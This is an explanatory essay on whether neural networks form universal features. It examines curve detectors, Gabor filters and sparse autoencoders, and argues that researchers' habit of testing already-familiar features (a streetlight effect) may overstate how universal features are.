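# The streetlight effect in the search for universal features in neural networks

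## What is a universal feature, and what is the streetlight effect?

Universality is the claim that different neural networks form matching internal parts as they learn. Two networks may start from different random weights, follow different designs or train on different data, and still develop detectors for the same things. A universal feature is one that reliably forms across networks and tasks. The idea matters most to mechanistic interpretability, a branch of AI research that studies the numbers inside a network to try to work out how it computes its answers. The streetlight effect is a bias in which people search where it is easy to look and then draw conclusions about places they haven't searched. It matters for universality because researchers often test the claim with features they already know how to recognise, and those may not be representative of the features networks contain.

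### Neurons, features and circuits

A neural network computes in layers of small units called neurons. Each neuron takes the numbers coming from the layer below, multiplies each by a weight, and adds up the results together with a constant. In a common design it passes the sum on if the sum is positive, and passes on zero otherwise:

a = max(0, w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b)

The output a is the neuron's activation. Training gradually adjusts the weights until the network's answers are good. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Understanding AI from the Inside* that people specify how a network learns but not what it learns, so anyone who wants to know what a neuron responds to has to examine the trained network.

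Much of the early search for universal features was in convolutional networks, which sort photographs into categories. Each neuron applies the same small patch of weights at every position in the image. Neurons in early layers respond to edges, and neurons in later layers respond to things like wheels or floppy ears.

A transformer language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words), turns each token into a long list of numbers, and passes these lists through many layers. Each layer adds the outputs of its attention heads and its feed-forward block to each token's list (Rai, Zhou and colleagues, 2024, *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models*). The attention heads bring in information from earlier tokens, and the feed-forward block contains the neurons. After the last layer, the model converts the final token's list into a probability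 for every possible next token. A researcher studying a language model can therefore inspect heads as well as neurons.

The definition of a feature is less settled. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Zoom In*, treat a feature as a direction, meaning a weighted combination of the neurons in a layer, which gives one number for each input. In the simplest case, all the weight is on a single neuron. Rai and colleagues define a feature as a human-interpretable property of the input that the model's activations encode. Bereska and Gavves (2024), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety*, object to making human interpretability part of the definition, and prefer to call features the units of a network's representation that cannot be broken down further.

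Here, a feature is a property of the input that a network represents, either as one neuron or as a direction across many, whether or not a person can describe it. If features had to be interpretable by definition, we could not ask whether uninterpretable ones recur across networks.

A circuit is a set of features or components, plus the weights connecting them, that carries out one computation. InceptionV1, an image network that Olah and colleagues studied closely, contains a neuron that responds to cars. Its weights connect it to window features at the top of its patch of the image and wheel features at the bottom. Features can come in families, which are groups of neurons in one layer that detect variations of one thing, such as curves at different angles.

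InceptionV1 has a car detector, but the next layer has no neuron that responds only to cars. Instead, the network spreads the car signal across several neurons that mainly respond to dogs. Olah and colleagues call this superposition, and suspect that it lets a network store more features than it has neurons. It works as long as cars and dogs seldom appear together.

A neuron that responds to several unrelated things is polysemantic. One neuron in InceptionV1 responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs, and Olah and colleagues found no hidden quality that the three share. Such neurons make circuits hard to read, because if two neurons with five meanings each are connected, the single weight between them could represent any of 25 relations between their meanings. They also make it hard to say what it would mean to find "the same neuron" in a second network.

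### The claim of 2020

Later work on universality usually refers to the statement in *Zoom In*: "Analogous features and circuits form across models and tasks." This was the last of three claims that Olah and colleagues, then at OpenAI, labelled speculative. They followed the example of the biologist Theodor Schwann, who made three claims about cells in 1839. Two survive in modern biology, but the third was badly wrong. Olah and colleagues thought a strong claim was worth stating even at the risk of being wrong.

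Olah and colleagues started their argument from the first layer, where researchers widely accept that image networks learn Gabor filters, which detect a short stretch of stripes at a particular angle. They asked whether, if later layers also contain meaningful features, it would be surprising for those to recur across networks too.

Beyond that, they had only what they called "anecdotal" evidence. They had seen a couple of low-level features form in several image networks, including AlexNet, InceptionV1, InceptionV3 and residual networks, and in networks trained on Places365, a collection of scene photographs, instead of the usual ImageNet. The two they illustrated were curve detectors and high-low frequency detectors, which respond to fine texture on one side and coarse texture on the other. They suspected that universality was likely true, but said that further work would have to show whether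 these features were "the exception or the rule".

They also said what better evidence would look like. Earlier researchers had found neurons in different networks whose activations rise and fall together, but a detector for fur texture and a detector for dog bodies would do that too, since furry things are often dogs. Better evidence would require researchers to characterise several features carefully, show that the same features, and not merely correlated ones, form in many networks, and then show that the same pattern of weights connects them in each.

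Later statements of the claim tend to be narrower. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) limits it to similar networks trained on similar data, omitting the "tasks" included in the 2020 version. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (2026) uses a related distinction from Bereska and Gavves. The strong version of the claim is that all networks converge on the same basic building blocks. The weak version is that the features that form depend on the task, the data and the architecture, and that networks under the same constraints arrive at similar solutions. Evidence for the weak version is easier to get but supports a more limited conclusion.

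### Looking under the lamp

The streetlight story predates its use in science. In *Joke*, a message to a mailing list on American dialect, O'Toole (2013) traced it to the Boston Herald of 24 May 1924, the earliest printing he knew of. In that version, a policeman finds a man on his hands and knees in Copley Square around midnight. The man lost a two-dollar bill on Atlantic Avenue but is searching the square because the light is better there.

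The philosopher Abraham Kaplan brought the story into methodology with *The Conduct of Inquiry* (1964), a book on how behavioural scientists work. He described a drunkard looking for a key and called the error the principle of the drunkard's search. Kaplan (1980), looking back on the book in *This Week's Citation Classic*, listed it among the common shortcomings he had tried to identify, along with the "law of the instrument", by which a boy with a hammer finds that everything needs pounding.

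The joke works because the man knows where he dropped the money. *Looking under the lamppost* (2023), a post on the blog The Universe of Disco, points out that someone who doesn't know where he dropped his wallet is right to start under the lamp, provided he is prepared to search the dark alley afterwards. Interpretability researchers don't know in advance which features recur across networks, so it is reasonable for them to start with the ones that are easiest to test. They go wrong when they assume that what they find about those features holds for all features.

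That slide is easy to make because "universality" can refer to two different claims. One is that a particular feature recurs across networks, which a researcher can support by finding it in one network after another. The other is that features in general recur. This is a claim about the proportion of features that recur, so supporting it requires a representative sample of features.

Suppose, to take invented numbers, that a layer contains 1,000 features, of which 50 recur in other networks. Researchers have good tests for 20 features, and all 20 happen to be among the 50. Every test succeeds, and the success rate is 100% where the true share is 5%. In symbols, with R for "recurs" and T for "someone tested it":

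P(R | T) = P(R) × P(T | R) / P(T)

The observed rate matches the true rate only if researchers are as likely to test a recurring feature as any other feature in the layer. Here they tested 40% of the recurring features (20 of 50) but only 2% of all features (20 of 1,000), so the estimate is 20 times too high. Testing more networks would not correct the estimate, since the same 20 features would recur in each one.

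Experiments described in *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025) suggest that features that are easy to find may also be more likely to recur across networks. Researchers trained a small network to report two properties of its input, one simple (a linear function of the input) and one complicated (a highly nonlinear function). The network learned both perfectly, yet in its second-to-last layer the simple property accounted for over half of the variation in activations and the complicated one for about 5%. Networks trained only on hard tasks also resembled networks trained on easier tasks more than they resembled others trained on the same hard tasks. This is partly because networks learn simple properties sooner, and partly because they can compute a complicated property in several ways, which produce different activations.

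So simple features are both easier to detect and more similar across networks, which would bias the sample and make features seem more universal than they are. These were small networks trained on artificial data, though Lampinen and colleagues report similar biases in transformers and convolutional networks. Poor detection can also hide universality. All the networks trained on a hard task did compute the hard feature, so in one sense it recurred every time, but the comparison did not detect this.

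### Prespecified, familiar, legible

The phrase "features we already knew to look for" conflates three properties that don't always occur together. A feature is *prespecified* if someone named it before the search began, *familiar* if it was already known from neuroscience, linguistics or earlier networks, and *legible* if a person can describe it in a short phrase after seeing how it behaves.

| Example | Prespecified | Familiar | Legible |
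|---|---|---|---|
| Gabor filters in the first layer of an image network | yes | yes | yes |
| A test for whether a language model represents "this is Python code" | yes | no | yes |
| Neurons that track quotation marks or brackets, found by inspection | no | yes | yes |
| High-low frequency detectors, when researchers first noticed them | no | no | yes |
| Patterns that sway an image network but that people cannot see | no | no | no |

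The Python case, a worked example from Rai and colleagues, counts as unfamiliar because the category comes from neither neuroscience nor linguistics, though an earlier sighting in another network would change that. Barez and colleagues recount that researchers found the bracket neurons in the mid-2010s by going through the neurons of text-processing networks by hand. The researchers didn't have to name brackets beforehand, but they already knew what a bracket was. The last row is based on adversarial examples, which are images changed too slightly for people to notice but enough to fool a network. Bereska and Gavves cite work that interprets these as real features that are meaningful to the network but that people can't understand.

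The three combinations missing from the table all involve an illegible feature that was named in advance or already known, and it is hard to name or know a feature without a description of it. A researcher could take an unexplained neuron from one network and look for its match in another, but the target would then be a pattern of activations with no name.

Whether a feature is prespecified or familiar also depends on when the search takes place. Olah and colleagues did not anticipate high-low frequency detectors, but once they had described them, anyone checking for them in another network was looking for a prespecified and familiar target. Finding them in a second network is good evidence that this feature recurs. Whether it also supports the broader claim about universality depends on how the feature was originally added to the list of features to look for.

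### Two ways of searching

In a targeted search, researchers choose a feature and then test networks for it. As Rai and colleagues describe the process, the researcher usually starts with a hypothesis, such as "this layer encodes whether the input is Python code", and collects text labeled as Python or not. She then trains a probe, a small classifier that takes only the network's activations as input, and checks whether it can predict the labels on new text. One study that Rai and colleagues discuss used this method to test seven language models for 100 features chosen in advance. The method gives clear answers about the features tested, but it cannot find features that nobody thought to test.

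In unsupervised discovery, researchers don't choose a feature to look for in advance. They may compare every neuron in one network with every neuron in another, or train a sparse autoencoder, a small network that rewrites activations as a sum of a few directions from a large learned set. Rai and colleagues divide open-ended work on features into two steps, observing and explaining. First, a tool produces something to examine, such as the passages on which a neuron fires most strongly. Then a person or another language model tries to identify what those passages have in common.

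Searching without a predefined target does not remove the streetlight effect, because each tool detects some features more easily than others. One popular technique translates a model's intermediate activations into the words it is leaning towards as its next output. Rai and colleagues give the example of a model completing "English translation for nourriture is" with "food". The model may well represent the fact that "nourriture" is French, but the technique would probably miss it, since that fact is not a candidate for the next word. Researchers can also select for legibility when they explain what they have found. In one study, human raters had to mark a neuron interpretable if a single rule or category covered at least 80% of its strongest firings, and not interpretable otherwise. Reporting only the interpretable neurons would then favor features that people can easily describe.

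### What carries over from one network to another

Researchers disagree about how much depends on universality. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* presents it as a premise without which attempts to understand language models would be "practically doomed to failure", because every network could solve the same task in its own way. *On the geometry and topology of representations* (2025) is nearly as pessimistic. Olah and colleagues were less worried. If universality were true in the strongest sense, they wrote, one could imagine a "periodic table of visual features" to consult for any network. If it were mostly false, researchers would have to concentrate on a few models of particular importance to society "and hope they stop changing every year". The work would then take more effort, but it could continue.

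As the calmer view holds, circuits seem worth studying even if they aren't universal, since a true account of one network stays true whatever other networks do. But much published work studies small or toy models, and it interests other people mainly for what it implies about large ones. Rai and colleagues write that if universality holds, findings from small models transfer to large ones that nobody has examined, and if it doesn't, each model has to be investigated separately for each task.

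Some researchers already assume that findings about features transfer between models. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* examines claims by the AI company Anthropic about features in its model Claude 3 Sonnet. Outsiders cannot inspect that model, so the study uses Llama 3.1-8B, a smaller model that anyone can download, and assumes a weak form of universality to argue that its results are at least indicative. Justifying that assumption requires showing that features in general recur across models, not just that curve detectors do.

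## How does a targeted search work, and what did it find for curve detectors?

A curve detector is a neuron that fires when a curved line or boundary, bending in a particular direction, appears in its patch of the image. Gorton (2024), in *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, calls these neurons probably the best characterised in that network, so they show what a careful targeted search can achieve. In a targeted search, researchers choose a target, make inputs or a score that should reveal it, decide what counts as a pass, check the units that pass, and repeat the test in another network. They can miss something at every step.

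### Choosing the target

InceptionV1 has around 10,000 neurons, and Olah's team at OpenAI set out to go through them one by one. In the conference slides *An Introduction to Circuits in CNNs*, Olah (2020) estimated that the team understood about 3,000 of them quite well, with about 80% coverage in the early layers. Olah and colleagues describe curve detectors as the kind of feature one might guess a network has before looking, and neuroscientists had already used drawn curves to probe cells in the visual system. Curve detectors were therefore familiar and easy to interpret from the start, and anyone who looked for them in a second network was looking for a feature specified in advance.

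The team expected to spend a week on curve detectors but spent months. They had good reasons to pick them. Sceptics doubted that neurons past the first layer correspond to anything meaningful, and a curve is only a small step up from the Gabor filters that nearly everyone accepts as meaningful. Curves are easy to draw by computer. The neurons also sit only a few layers above the pixels, so the researchers could trace their inputs back to the image.

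Those reasons make sense for convincing a sceptic that at least one such feature exists, but they are bad reasons for choosing a sample of features, because each favours features that are simple and easy to test. In the experiments Lampinen and colleagues describe, simple properties were also the ones that made networks look alike.

The search also needs a definition of which neurons count as curve detectors. The family consists of ten neurons in mixed3b, an early layer, that respond to curves with a radius of about 60 pixels. Olah and colleagues exclude neurons that use curves to detect something larger, such as circles, spirals or hourglass shapes, and neurons that respond to straight lines or sharp corners.

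It isn't always clear whether a neuron is a curve detector. One neuron in the next layer looks like a detector for upward-facing curves, except that it also fires at two other angles. Photographs that activate it show the tops of cups and pans, seen at a slant. The team decided it was better described as a detector for tilted circles, and conceded that such decisions can be subjective. Someone whose only category was "curve" would probably have recorded it as a messy curve detector or discarded it.

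### Drawing the stimuli

ImageNet photographs contain plenty of curves, but they don't come with labels for angle and radius. The team therefore wrote a program that draws curves and varies two properties, orientation θ and radius r. They showed the drawings to the network and measured how far each neuron's activation rose above its usual level:

z(θ, r) = (a(θ, r) − μ) / σ

Here a(θ, r) is the neuron's activation on a drawing, and μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of its activations on ordinary images. The strongest activations were 24 standard deviations above the mean. Plotting the response against orientation gives a tuning curve, a standard tool in visual neuroscience. Each of the ten neurons responds most at one orientation, and its response falls away gradually on both sides. The response varies much less with radius. The neurons even respond a little to straight edges, which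 are curves of infinite radius.

The drawings show that neuron 379, one of the ten, is not just a clock detector, because a plain drawn arc excites it too. Photographs alone could not rule this out, since many of those that excited it most show clocks. The neurons also still responded when the team changed the colours and filled in the shapes. They responded more weakly to angles made of two straight lines, and the responses grew as the team gradually rounded the corner into an arc.

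For the rotation test, the team again used photographs, rotating images that made one neuron fire. As the images turned, that neuron gradually stopped firing and the neuron tuned to the next orientation started. This suggests that the ten neurons in the family detect rotated versions of the same thing. To show the whole family at once, the team plotted each neuron's response around a circle, with distance from the centre showing its strength. They called this a radial tuning curve.

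All of these tests measure how a neuron responds to curves and to things that resemble curves. The team acknowledged that they could not draw every shape, and chose angles as a good test case. A neuron that responded to both curves and, for example, cat legs would still produce an excellent tuning curve, because the test images included no cat legs.

Even for these neurons, the drawings don't capture everything that affects their responses. Some barely noticeable differences between drawings changed the response by several standard deviations. The team varied only two properties, and inferred that the much larger space of possible pixel patterns contains more such sensitivities.

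Curve detectors also respond more strongly when short lines stick out of the curve at right angles, like the teeth of a comb. The team suggested several explanations, including wheel spokes, the marks around a clock face and a by-product of how the network builds line detectors, but did not clearly favour any of them. Tests using only smooth arcs would not have revealed this preference. It is easiest to see in images generated by maximising a neuron's activation, a method that does not require anyone to guess the shape beforehand.

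### Deciding what counts as a pass

Researchers normally need a cut-off, such as a minimum score, to automate a targeted search. Olah and colleagues judge curve detectors on several kinds of evidence together and give no such number. They came closest to measuring accuracy in an experiment on neuron 379, in which one researcher sorted more than 800 images by hand without seeing how strongly the neuron had fired on each. He used four categories: curves at the right orientation, imperfect curves, images with no curve, and curves more than 45 degrees off.

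When the neuron fired strongly, the image reliably contained a suitable curve. But the neuron fires in about 11% of cases, usually weakly, and many of the images that activated it were not ones he had classed as curves. After adjusting for how common each level of activation is, the team also found that most of the images he had classed as curves activated the neuron weakly or not at all. A simple count of hits and misses would therefore make it look like a poor detector.

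The team argued for weighting each case by the strength of the activation, as a rough measure of how much it influences the rest of the network:

share from curves = Σ a · p(a) · P(curve | a) / Σ a · p(a)

In this formula, p(a) is how often the activation a occurs, and P(curve | a) is the share of images with that activation that the researcher labelled as curves or imperfect curves. The result was 55%. The same neuron can therefore look almost perfect, middling or bad, depending on whether one examines its strongest firings, its total output or its typical firing.

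The team attributed the other 45% to labelling mistakes and to noisy images that activated the neuron by accident. They had some evidence for the mistakes. After looking at hundreds of curves, the researcher began to see afterimages and could no longer tell whether faint curves were really there. When the team visualised what in each image had activated the neuron, they found subtle curves that he had missed in many of the images.

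That is plausible, but a little circular. The visualisation draws whatever the neuron's inputs respond to, and many of those inputs are themselves detectors for lines and small curves, so it would tend to show curves whether or not a person could find one in the photograph. The neuron could still be a curve detector despite the 55% figure, but it may also respond to other things.

A pass mark can also exclude units that matter. The radial tuning curves for mixed3b have two large gaps at the top and smaller ones at the bottom, which seems at odds with Olah and colleagues' statement that the family covers the full 360 degrees. The team explained this partly by noting that the layer also contains "double curve" detectors, which respond to curves at two very different orientations and help to fill the gaps. A rule that required a single peak in the tuning curve would reject these detectors.

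Other features may go unnoticed because they are always small parts of many neurons, so no single neuron passes the test. Olah's slides list this possibility as an open question. It turned out to be true of some curve detectors. Gorton later used a sparse autoencoder to find additional ones that fill several of the gaps. The neuron-by-neuron search had missed them, even though they were in the layer where people had looked hardest.

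### Confirming the units

Olah and colleagues give seven arguments that these neurons detect curves. Three are the drawings, the rotation test and the photographs that make the neurons fire. A fourth is feature visualisation, in which a program repeatedly adjusts an image's pixels to raise one neuron's activation. For these neurons, the program produces curves. Everything in the final image is there because it raised the activation, which shows that curves cause the firing rather than merely accompany it.

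Feature visualisation could also have shown that the neurons respond to something besides curves. The team added a term that favours images unlike each other, and the program still produced only curves. This is better evidence of purity than any tuning curve, because nobody had to think of the alternative first. It is weaker evidence about faint responses, because the program searches for images that excite the neuron most.

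The remaining three arguments come from the weights, which makes the curve detector case unusual. One concerns how the network builds the detector. Mixed3b's curve detectors take much of their input from smaller, cruder curve detectors in the layer below. The weights connecting a smaller detector to a full curve detector of the same orientation form a 5 × 5 grid, with one weight for each relative position. The positive weights lie along an arc, with small negative or zero weights around them. In effect, the neuron adds up evidence for a short, correctly oriented piece of curve at each point along the arc. Smaller detectors for the opposite orientation have negative weights, so they suppress the neuron. For a curve detector tuned to a different angle, the whole pattern of weights rotates to match.

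Another argument is that neurons in the next layer that respond to circles, spirals and three-dimensional curvature take input from the curve detectors in the way one would expect if the detectors' output indicated a curve.

Finally, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021) rebuilt the detectors by hand in *Curve Circuits*. They wrote a small Python program that filled in the weights of an empty network according to their understanding of the algorithm, without copying the trained values. The reimplementation takes roughly 50,000 weights and, according to Olah's slides, spans hundreds of neurons over five layers. Many of these neurons are rotated copies of one another, which makes the task easier. When tested on drawn curves, the hand-built neurons approximated the trained ones across a range of radii and orientations.

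This is a demanding test of understanding, and few claims about neural networks have passed one like it. But the comparison used drawn curves, so it shows that the algorithm the team described is enough to produce the neurons' response to curves, but not whether the trained neurons do anything else. The handmade copies were also less robust to colour and texture than the originals, so the trained network does something there that the copies do not.

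The team claimed that curve detectors are pure, in that they have no meaningful secondary function, and argued that any such function would have to be rare. They considered the weak responses to edges and angles a natural extension of the algorithm for curves. Olah and colleagues are more cautious in their summary, and write that the seven arguments don't "fully exclude the possibility of some rare secondary case". Any other stimuli that activate the detectors must be rare or cause weaker activations.

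How reassuring this is depends on how reliable the reading of the weights is. In principle, the weights are the only evidence here that covers every possible input, since they determine the neuron's response even to images nobody thought of. Olah and colleagues saw nothing in them to suggest a second cause of firing, but they also say they don't understand the role of many smaller weights. Many small weights can together produce a response if the right inputs are active at the same time.

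A rare secondary function hardly affects the claim that curve detectors exist, but it matters more for the claim that they are universal. Suppose the curve detector in one network also fires weakly on fur, and its counterpart in another also fires weakly on lettering. Anyone testing them only with curves would conclude that the two networks had learned the same feature.

### Carrying the test to other networks

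The cross-network evidence from 2020 is much thinner than the evidence about InceptionV1. Olah and colleagues report finding curve detectors in every non-trivial vision model they had carefully examined, but they don't give the number of models. They show these neurons in AlexNet, InceptionV1, VGG19 and ResNetV2-50, which are all convolutional networks. They also report that the same low-level features appeared in the Places365 networks and formed repeatedly in plain convolutional networks that they trained from scratch on ImageNet.

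They don't explain how they picked the example neurons from each network, and they give no counts or scores for the networks beyond InceptionV1. The seven arguments are about the neurons in InceptionV1. The evidence for the other networks consists of examples of neurons that look like curve detectors, without the drawings, the analysis of weights or the handmade copy. Olah and colleagues themselves called this evidence anecdotal.

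The team planned three articles on curve detectors, one on how the neurons behave, one on their circuits and one comparing them across models. Distill, the online journal that hosted the project, lists only the first two. So no published study in that series combined the strongest tests with the widest range of networks.

It also matters which networks count as non-trivial vision models. According to Olah's slides, some networks, such as ones trained to play Atari games, seem largely not to learn features that correspond to anything meaningful. Those networks process images too. If researchers leave out networks that don't develop recognisable features, a claim about all the networks they examined becomes easier to satisfy.

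### Curve detectors in vision transformers

All the networks in the 2020 list are convolutional. A vision transformer instead cuts the image into square patches, commonly 16 pixels wide, treats each patch as a token, and combines information across patches through attention. If curve detectors also form in vision transformers, the design of convolutional networks can't fully explain them.

*Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) provides the most direct test. The researchers trained sparse autoencoders on every layer they studied in three transformers: one trained on labelled images, one trained to match images to captions (CLIP) and one trained without labels (DINOv2). They then annotated about 6,600 of the resulting features by hand, 200 per layer, and found curve detectors among them. They redrew the radial tuning curves for the second layer of the network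 trained on labelled images, and found that each curve detector fires for a specific angle and that together they cover the full range.

This result is impressive because it holds across a change of architecture and method, but the search was still partly targeted. The autoencoder was not trained to find any particular feature, but the researchers looked more closely at curves because curve detectors are famous from convolutional networks, and they chose the features by manual inspection. They acknowledge that manual annotation is subjective and will miss some subtle concepts. A tuning curve can confirm that features chosen because they look like curve detectors are tuned to angle, but it doesn't show how many equally common features have no counterpart in InceptionV1.

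The same study also looked for the circuit. The researchers took a feature that responds to the upper half of a round shape, and estimated how much each feature in the layers below contributed to it:

I(u → d) = (∂m/∂d) · (∂d/∂u) · (u − u′)

Here u is the activation of an earlier feature, d is the activation of a later feature it feeds, and m is the quantity to explain, in this case the activation of the curve feature. The term u − u′ is how far the earlier feature's activation is from its median. The two derivatives convert that difference into an estimated effect on m. Keeping only the strongest connections, the researchers found that colour-contrast features feed a line detector, which feeds a curve detector. That curve detector combines with line detectors to produce the more complex curve feature. The researchers describe this as mechanistically similar to the circuit in InceptionV1.

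The circuits are similar in their ingredients and the order in which those appear. But to keep the circuits small enough to read, the researchers averaged each feature over all the patches of the image, which discards where the lines lie relative to one another. That arrangement matters because lines can also make corners and squares, and it was the most persuasive evidence in InceptionV1, where the positive weights traced out an arc. The method also skips the attention and feed-forward blocks and captures their effects only indirectly, so it can't show that the transformer combines its lines by the same computation as InceptionV1.

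The early layers do seem to differ. One feature in the transformer's first layer detects L-shaped corners, but only when the corner fits inside a single patch. The researchers note that early features in these networks are more tied to individual patches than those in convolutional networks. If a test used only drawings of corners that each fit inside one patch, such a feature would look like an ordinary corner detector.

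More recent work has kept the neuroscientists' approach of using drawn stimuli. *IRIS* (2026), a framework for studying orientation in vision transformers, uses striped patterns that fade out towards the edges, in 720 combinations of 36 orientations, four stripe positions and five degrees of fineness. The stated reason for using them is that they allow precise control over a few interpretable properties, with little variation from image content. Curves were attractive in 2020 for much the same reason.

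*IRIS* would be a poor test for curve detectors because its orientations cover only half a turn. That is enough for stripes, which look the same upside down, but not for curves. In InceptionV1, curve detectors of opposite orientation suppress each other's response. Curve detectors also respond weakly to straight edges, so such a test could record one as a unit tuned to the angle of a line, and the results would not show that it prefers curves.

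## Why did researchers expect Gabor filters, and what does finding them show?

The fading stripes that *IRIS* shows to vision transformers are Gabor patterns. A neuron whose weights form such a pattern is a Gabor filter, and researchers expect to find some in the first layer of almost any network trained on photographs. Olah and colleagues started their case for universality from that expectation. The expectation is older than deep learning, and comes from recordings from cats' brains and later attempts to explain them with statistics. Neuroscientists have also had to ask whether their methods made Gabor-like cells look more typical than they are.

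### What a Gabor filter is

A Gabor filter is a wave of light and dark stripes multiplied by a bell-shaped hump, so the stripes are strongest in the middle and fade out towards the edges. The weight at position (x, y) is:

g(x, y) = exp(−(x′² + γ²y′²) / 2σ²) · cos(2πx′/λ + ψ)

x′ = x cos θ + y sin θ

y′ = −x sin θ + y cos θ

The exponential is the hump and the cosine is the wave. The angle θ sets the orientation by turning the axes so that x′ runs across the stripes and y′ runs along them. The wavelength λ is the distance from one light stripe to the next. The phase ψ shifts the stripes under the hump. At zero, a light stripe is in the centre, and at a quarter of a cycle, the centre is on a boundary between light and dark. The width σ sets how far the hump extends across the stripes, and γ sets how far it extends along them, with values below 1 making it longer than it is wide.

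The ratio of σ to λ decides how many stripes fit under the hump. A small ratio gives a single bar or edge, and a larger one gives several stripes. A neuron with these weights responds strongly when its patch of the image contains an edge or stripes that match the filter in angle, width and position.

### From cats to photographs

In the 1950s the physiologists David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel recorded from cells in the visual cortex of cats. They began by projecting spots from glass slides onto a screen. *Contrastive Topographic Models* (2020) recounts that spots had worked well on cells in the retina, but few cells in the cortex responded much to them. By Hubel's account, the breakthrough was an accident. As they pushed a slide into the projector, its edge cast a faint moving line across the screen, and a cell fired rapidly. They then tested lines deliberately and found that many cells responded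 most to lines at a particular angle.

In the first search for what cortical cells respond to, researchers used the wrong stimuli and found better ones only by luck. Lines, edges and gratings (regular stripes) then became the usual stimuli for cells in the primary visual cortex (V1), the first area of the cortex to process signals from the eyes.

The cells they found do matter for sight. *Clarifying the conceptual dimensions of representation in neuroscience* (2024) cites an experiment in which monkeys used eye movements to report the orientation they saw. Researchers could predict those reports better than chance from the firing of single V1 cells, even on trials where the picture contained no orientation.

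For decades the standard model of such a cell was a linear receptive field, meaning a set of weights applied to the image. Carandini, Demb and colleagues (2005), in *Do We Know What the Early Visual System Does?*, describe two versions for V1. A "simple" cell has one elongated filter, and any negative total counts as zero. A "complex" cell has two filters whose stripes are shifted relative to each other, and the model squares both totals and adds them:

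E = (g₁ · I)² + (g₂ · I)²

I is the image patch, and the dot means "multiply pixel by pixel and add up". If g₁ and g₂ are Gabor filters a quarter of a cycle apart, the response E stays roughly the same wherever the stripes fall under the hump. In the 1980s John Daugman proposed the two-dimensional Gabor formula as a description of simple cells, and Jones and Palmer fitted it to recordings from cats.

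Olshausen and Field proposed a reason for these shapes in 1996, starting from photographs. Their method, sparse coding, treats each small patch of an image as a sum of patterns from a learned set:

I(x) = Σᵢ aᵢφᵢ(x) + error

I(x) is the brightness at pixel x, φᵢ is one of the patterns, and aᵢ is the amount of it in this patch. A program adjusts the patterns and the amounts to make the following quantity as small as possible:

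Σₓ (I(x) − Σᵢ aᵢφᵢ(x))² + β Σᵢ S(aᵢ)

The first term measures how badly the sum reproduces the patch. The second penalizes using many patterns at once, and β sets the strength of the penalty. When the program runs on photographs of natural scenes, the patterns become small, oriented stripes much like the receptive fields of simple cells. *The Computational Lens* (2023) explains that the patterns resemble V1 only when the method requires sparseness. Olshausen and Field's *Sparse coding with an overcomplete basis set* (1997) then studied the case where there are more patterns than the image patch has dimensions. Sparse autoencoders apply much the same idea to a network's activations instead of to pixels.

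Bell and Sejnowski found similarly shaped filters in 1997 using independent component analysis, which looks for filters whose outputs are as statistically independent as possible.

Neither method contains the Gabor formula, so their results are better evidence than those of a search that tests only for Gabor filters. But these researchers were trying to explain V1, and they knew what simple cells looked like. A method that produced different patterns from the same photographs would probably have counted as a failed theory of V1, and fewer people would have heard of it.

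### What first layers contain

The first layer of AlexNet, a convolutional network for sorting photographs that Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton published in 2012, contained stripe filters at many angles and widths, along with blobs of colour. Yosinski and colleagues argued in 2014 that different networks form similar filters in their early layers, mostly Gabor filters and colour blobs, while later layers become more specific to the training data. A search that scored each filter by its resemblance to a black-and-white Gabor pattern would miss the colour blobs, even though they are easy to describe.

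Yosinski and colleagues also remarked that these filters are so common that anything else makes researchers suspect badly chosen settings or a software bug. This suspicion is sensible in engineering, but it biases the evidence for universality. If people fix or discard networks whose first layers look wrong, published networks will resemble one another more than trained networks in general do.

Counting the filters in a large collection of networks would help. Gavrikov and Keuper (2022), in *CNN Filter DB*, collected 647 publicly available convolutional networks, trained on 71 datasets for 11 kinds of task, and extracted about 1.46 billion filters from them. They kept only filters of 3 × 3 weights. Principal component analysis, a standard way to find the main directions in which data vary, gave them nine basic patterns, and every filter is a weighted sum of these. To compare two sets of filters,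 P and Q, they measured how differently the weights on each pattern are distributed:

D(P, Q) = Σᵢ vᵢ · KL(Pᵢ, Qᵢ)

KL is a symmetric version of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical, and vᵢ is the share of the variation that pattern i accounts for.

When they retrained a small network, ResNet-9, from different random starting weights, D stayed below 0.00053. For MobileNetv2 it reached 0.026, so how reproducible the filters are depends partly on the architecture. The filters were fairly similar across most tasks and types of image. Networks trained to tell computer-generated pictures from real ones were an exception, and their filters were close to random.

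Gavrikov and Keuper found that image classification networks differed from one another most in their early and deepest layers. They point out that this contradicts the common advice to keep early layers fixed when retraining a network on new data, because that advice relies on early layers being general.

On average, 12% of the filters in a layer did little because their weights were all close to zero, and in about a tenth of layers this was true of more than half of the filters. Gavrikov and Keuper suspect that many of these filters arise because networks are larger than their task requires. A researcher looking for Gabor filters would probably skip over them, but any estimate of what share of filters recur in a recognisable form should include them in the total.

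We cannot tell from the database how common Gabor filters are, because Gavrikov and Keuper did not sort the filters into types. The database includes only 3 × 3 filters, which have room for an edge or a bar but not for several fading stripes. This leaves out the larger first-layer filters of well-known networks such as AlexNet. The database is also weighted heavily towards classifiers trained on ImageNet. It does show that two networks with familiar-looking early filters can still differ measurably in their overall mix of filters.

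Even if every first layer contained Gabor filters, that would say little about the layers above. The way evidence should change one's opinion depends on a ratio:

new odds = old odds × P(Gabor | later layers match) / P(Gabor | later layers differ)

If ordinary photographs are enough to produce Gabor filters in the first layer, the filters are very likely to appear whether or not universality holds more broadly, so finding them barely changes the odds that it does. Finding them does refute the claim that networks never converge on anything, and it shows that training worked and that the images contained edges. But the first layer is unusual because its weights apply directly to pixels, so a researcher can view a filter as a small picture. Interpreting a later layer's weights requires first working out what its inputs represent.

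### The other 85% of V1

Olah and colleagues wrote that their arguments for curve detectors seem to meet the standards of evidence used in neuroscience. They also thanked neuroscientists for warning them about methodological weaknesses. Their acknowledgments include Bruno Olshausen, who had argued for years that the usual standards had left most of V1 unexplained.

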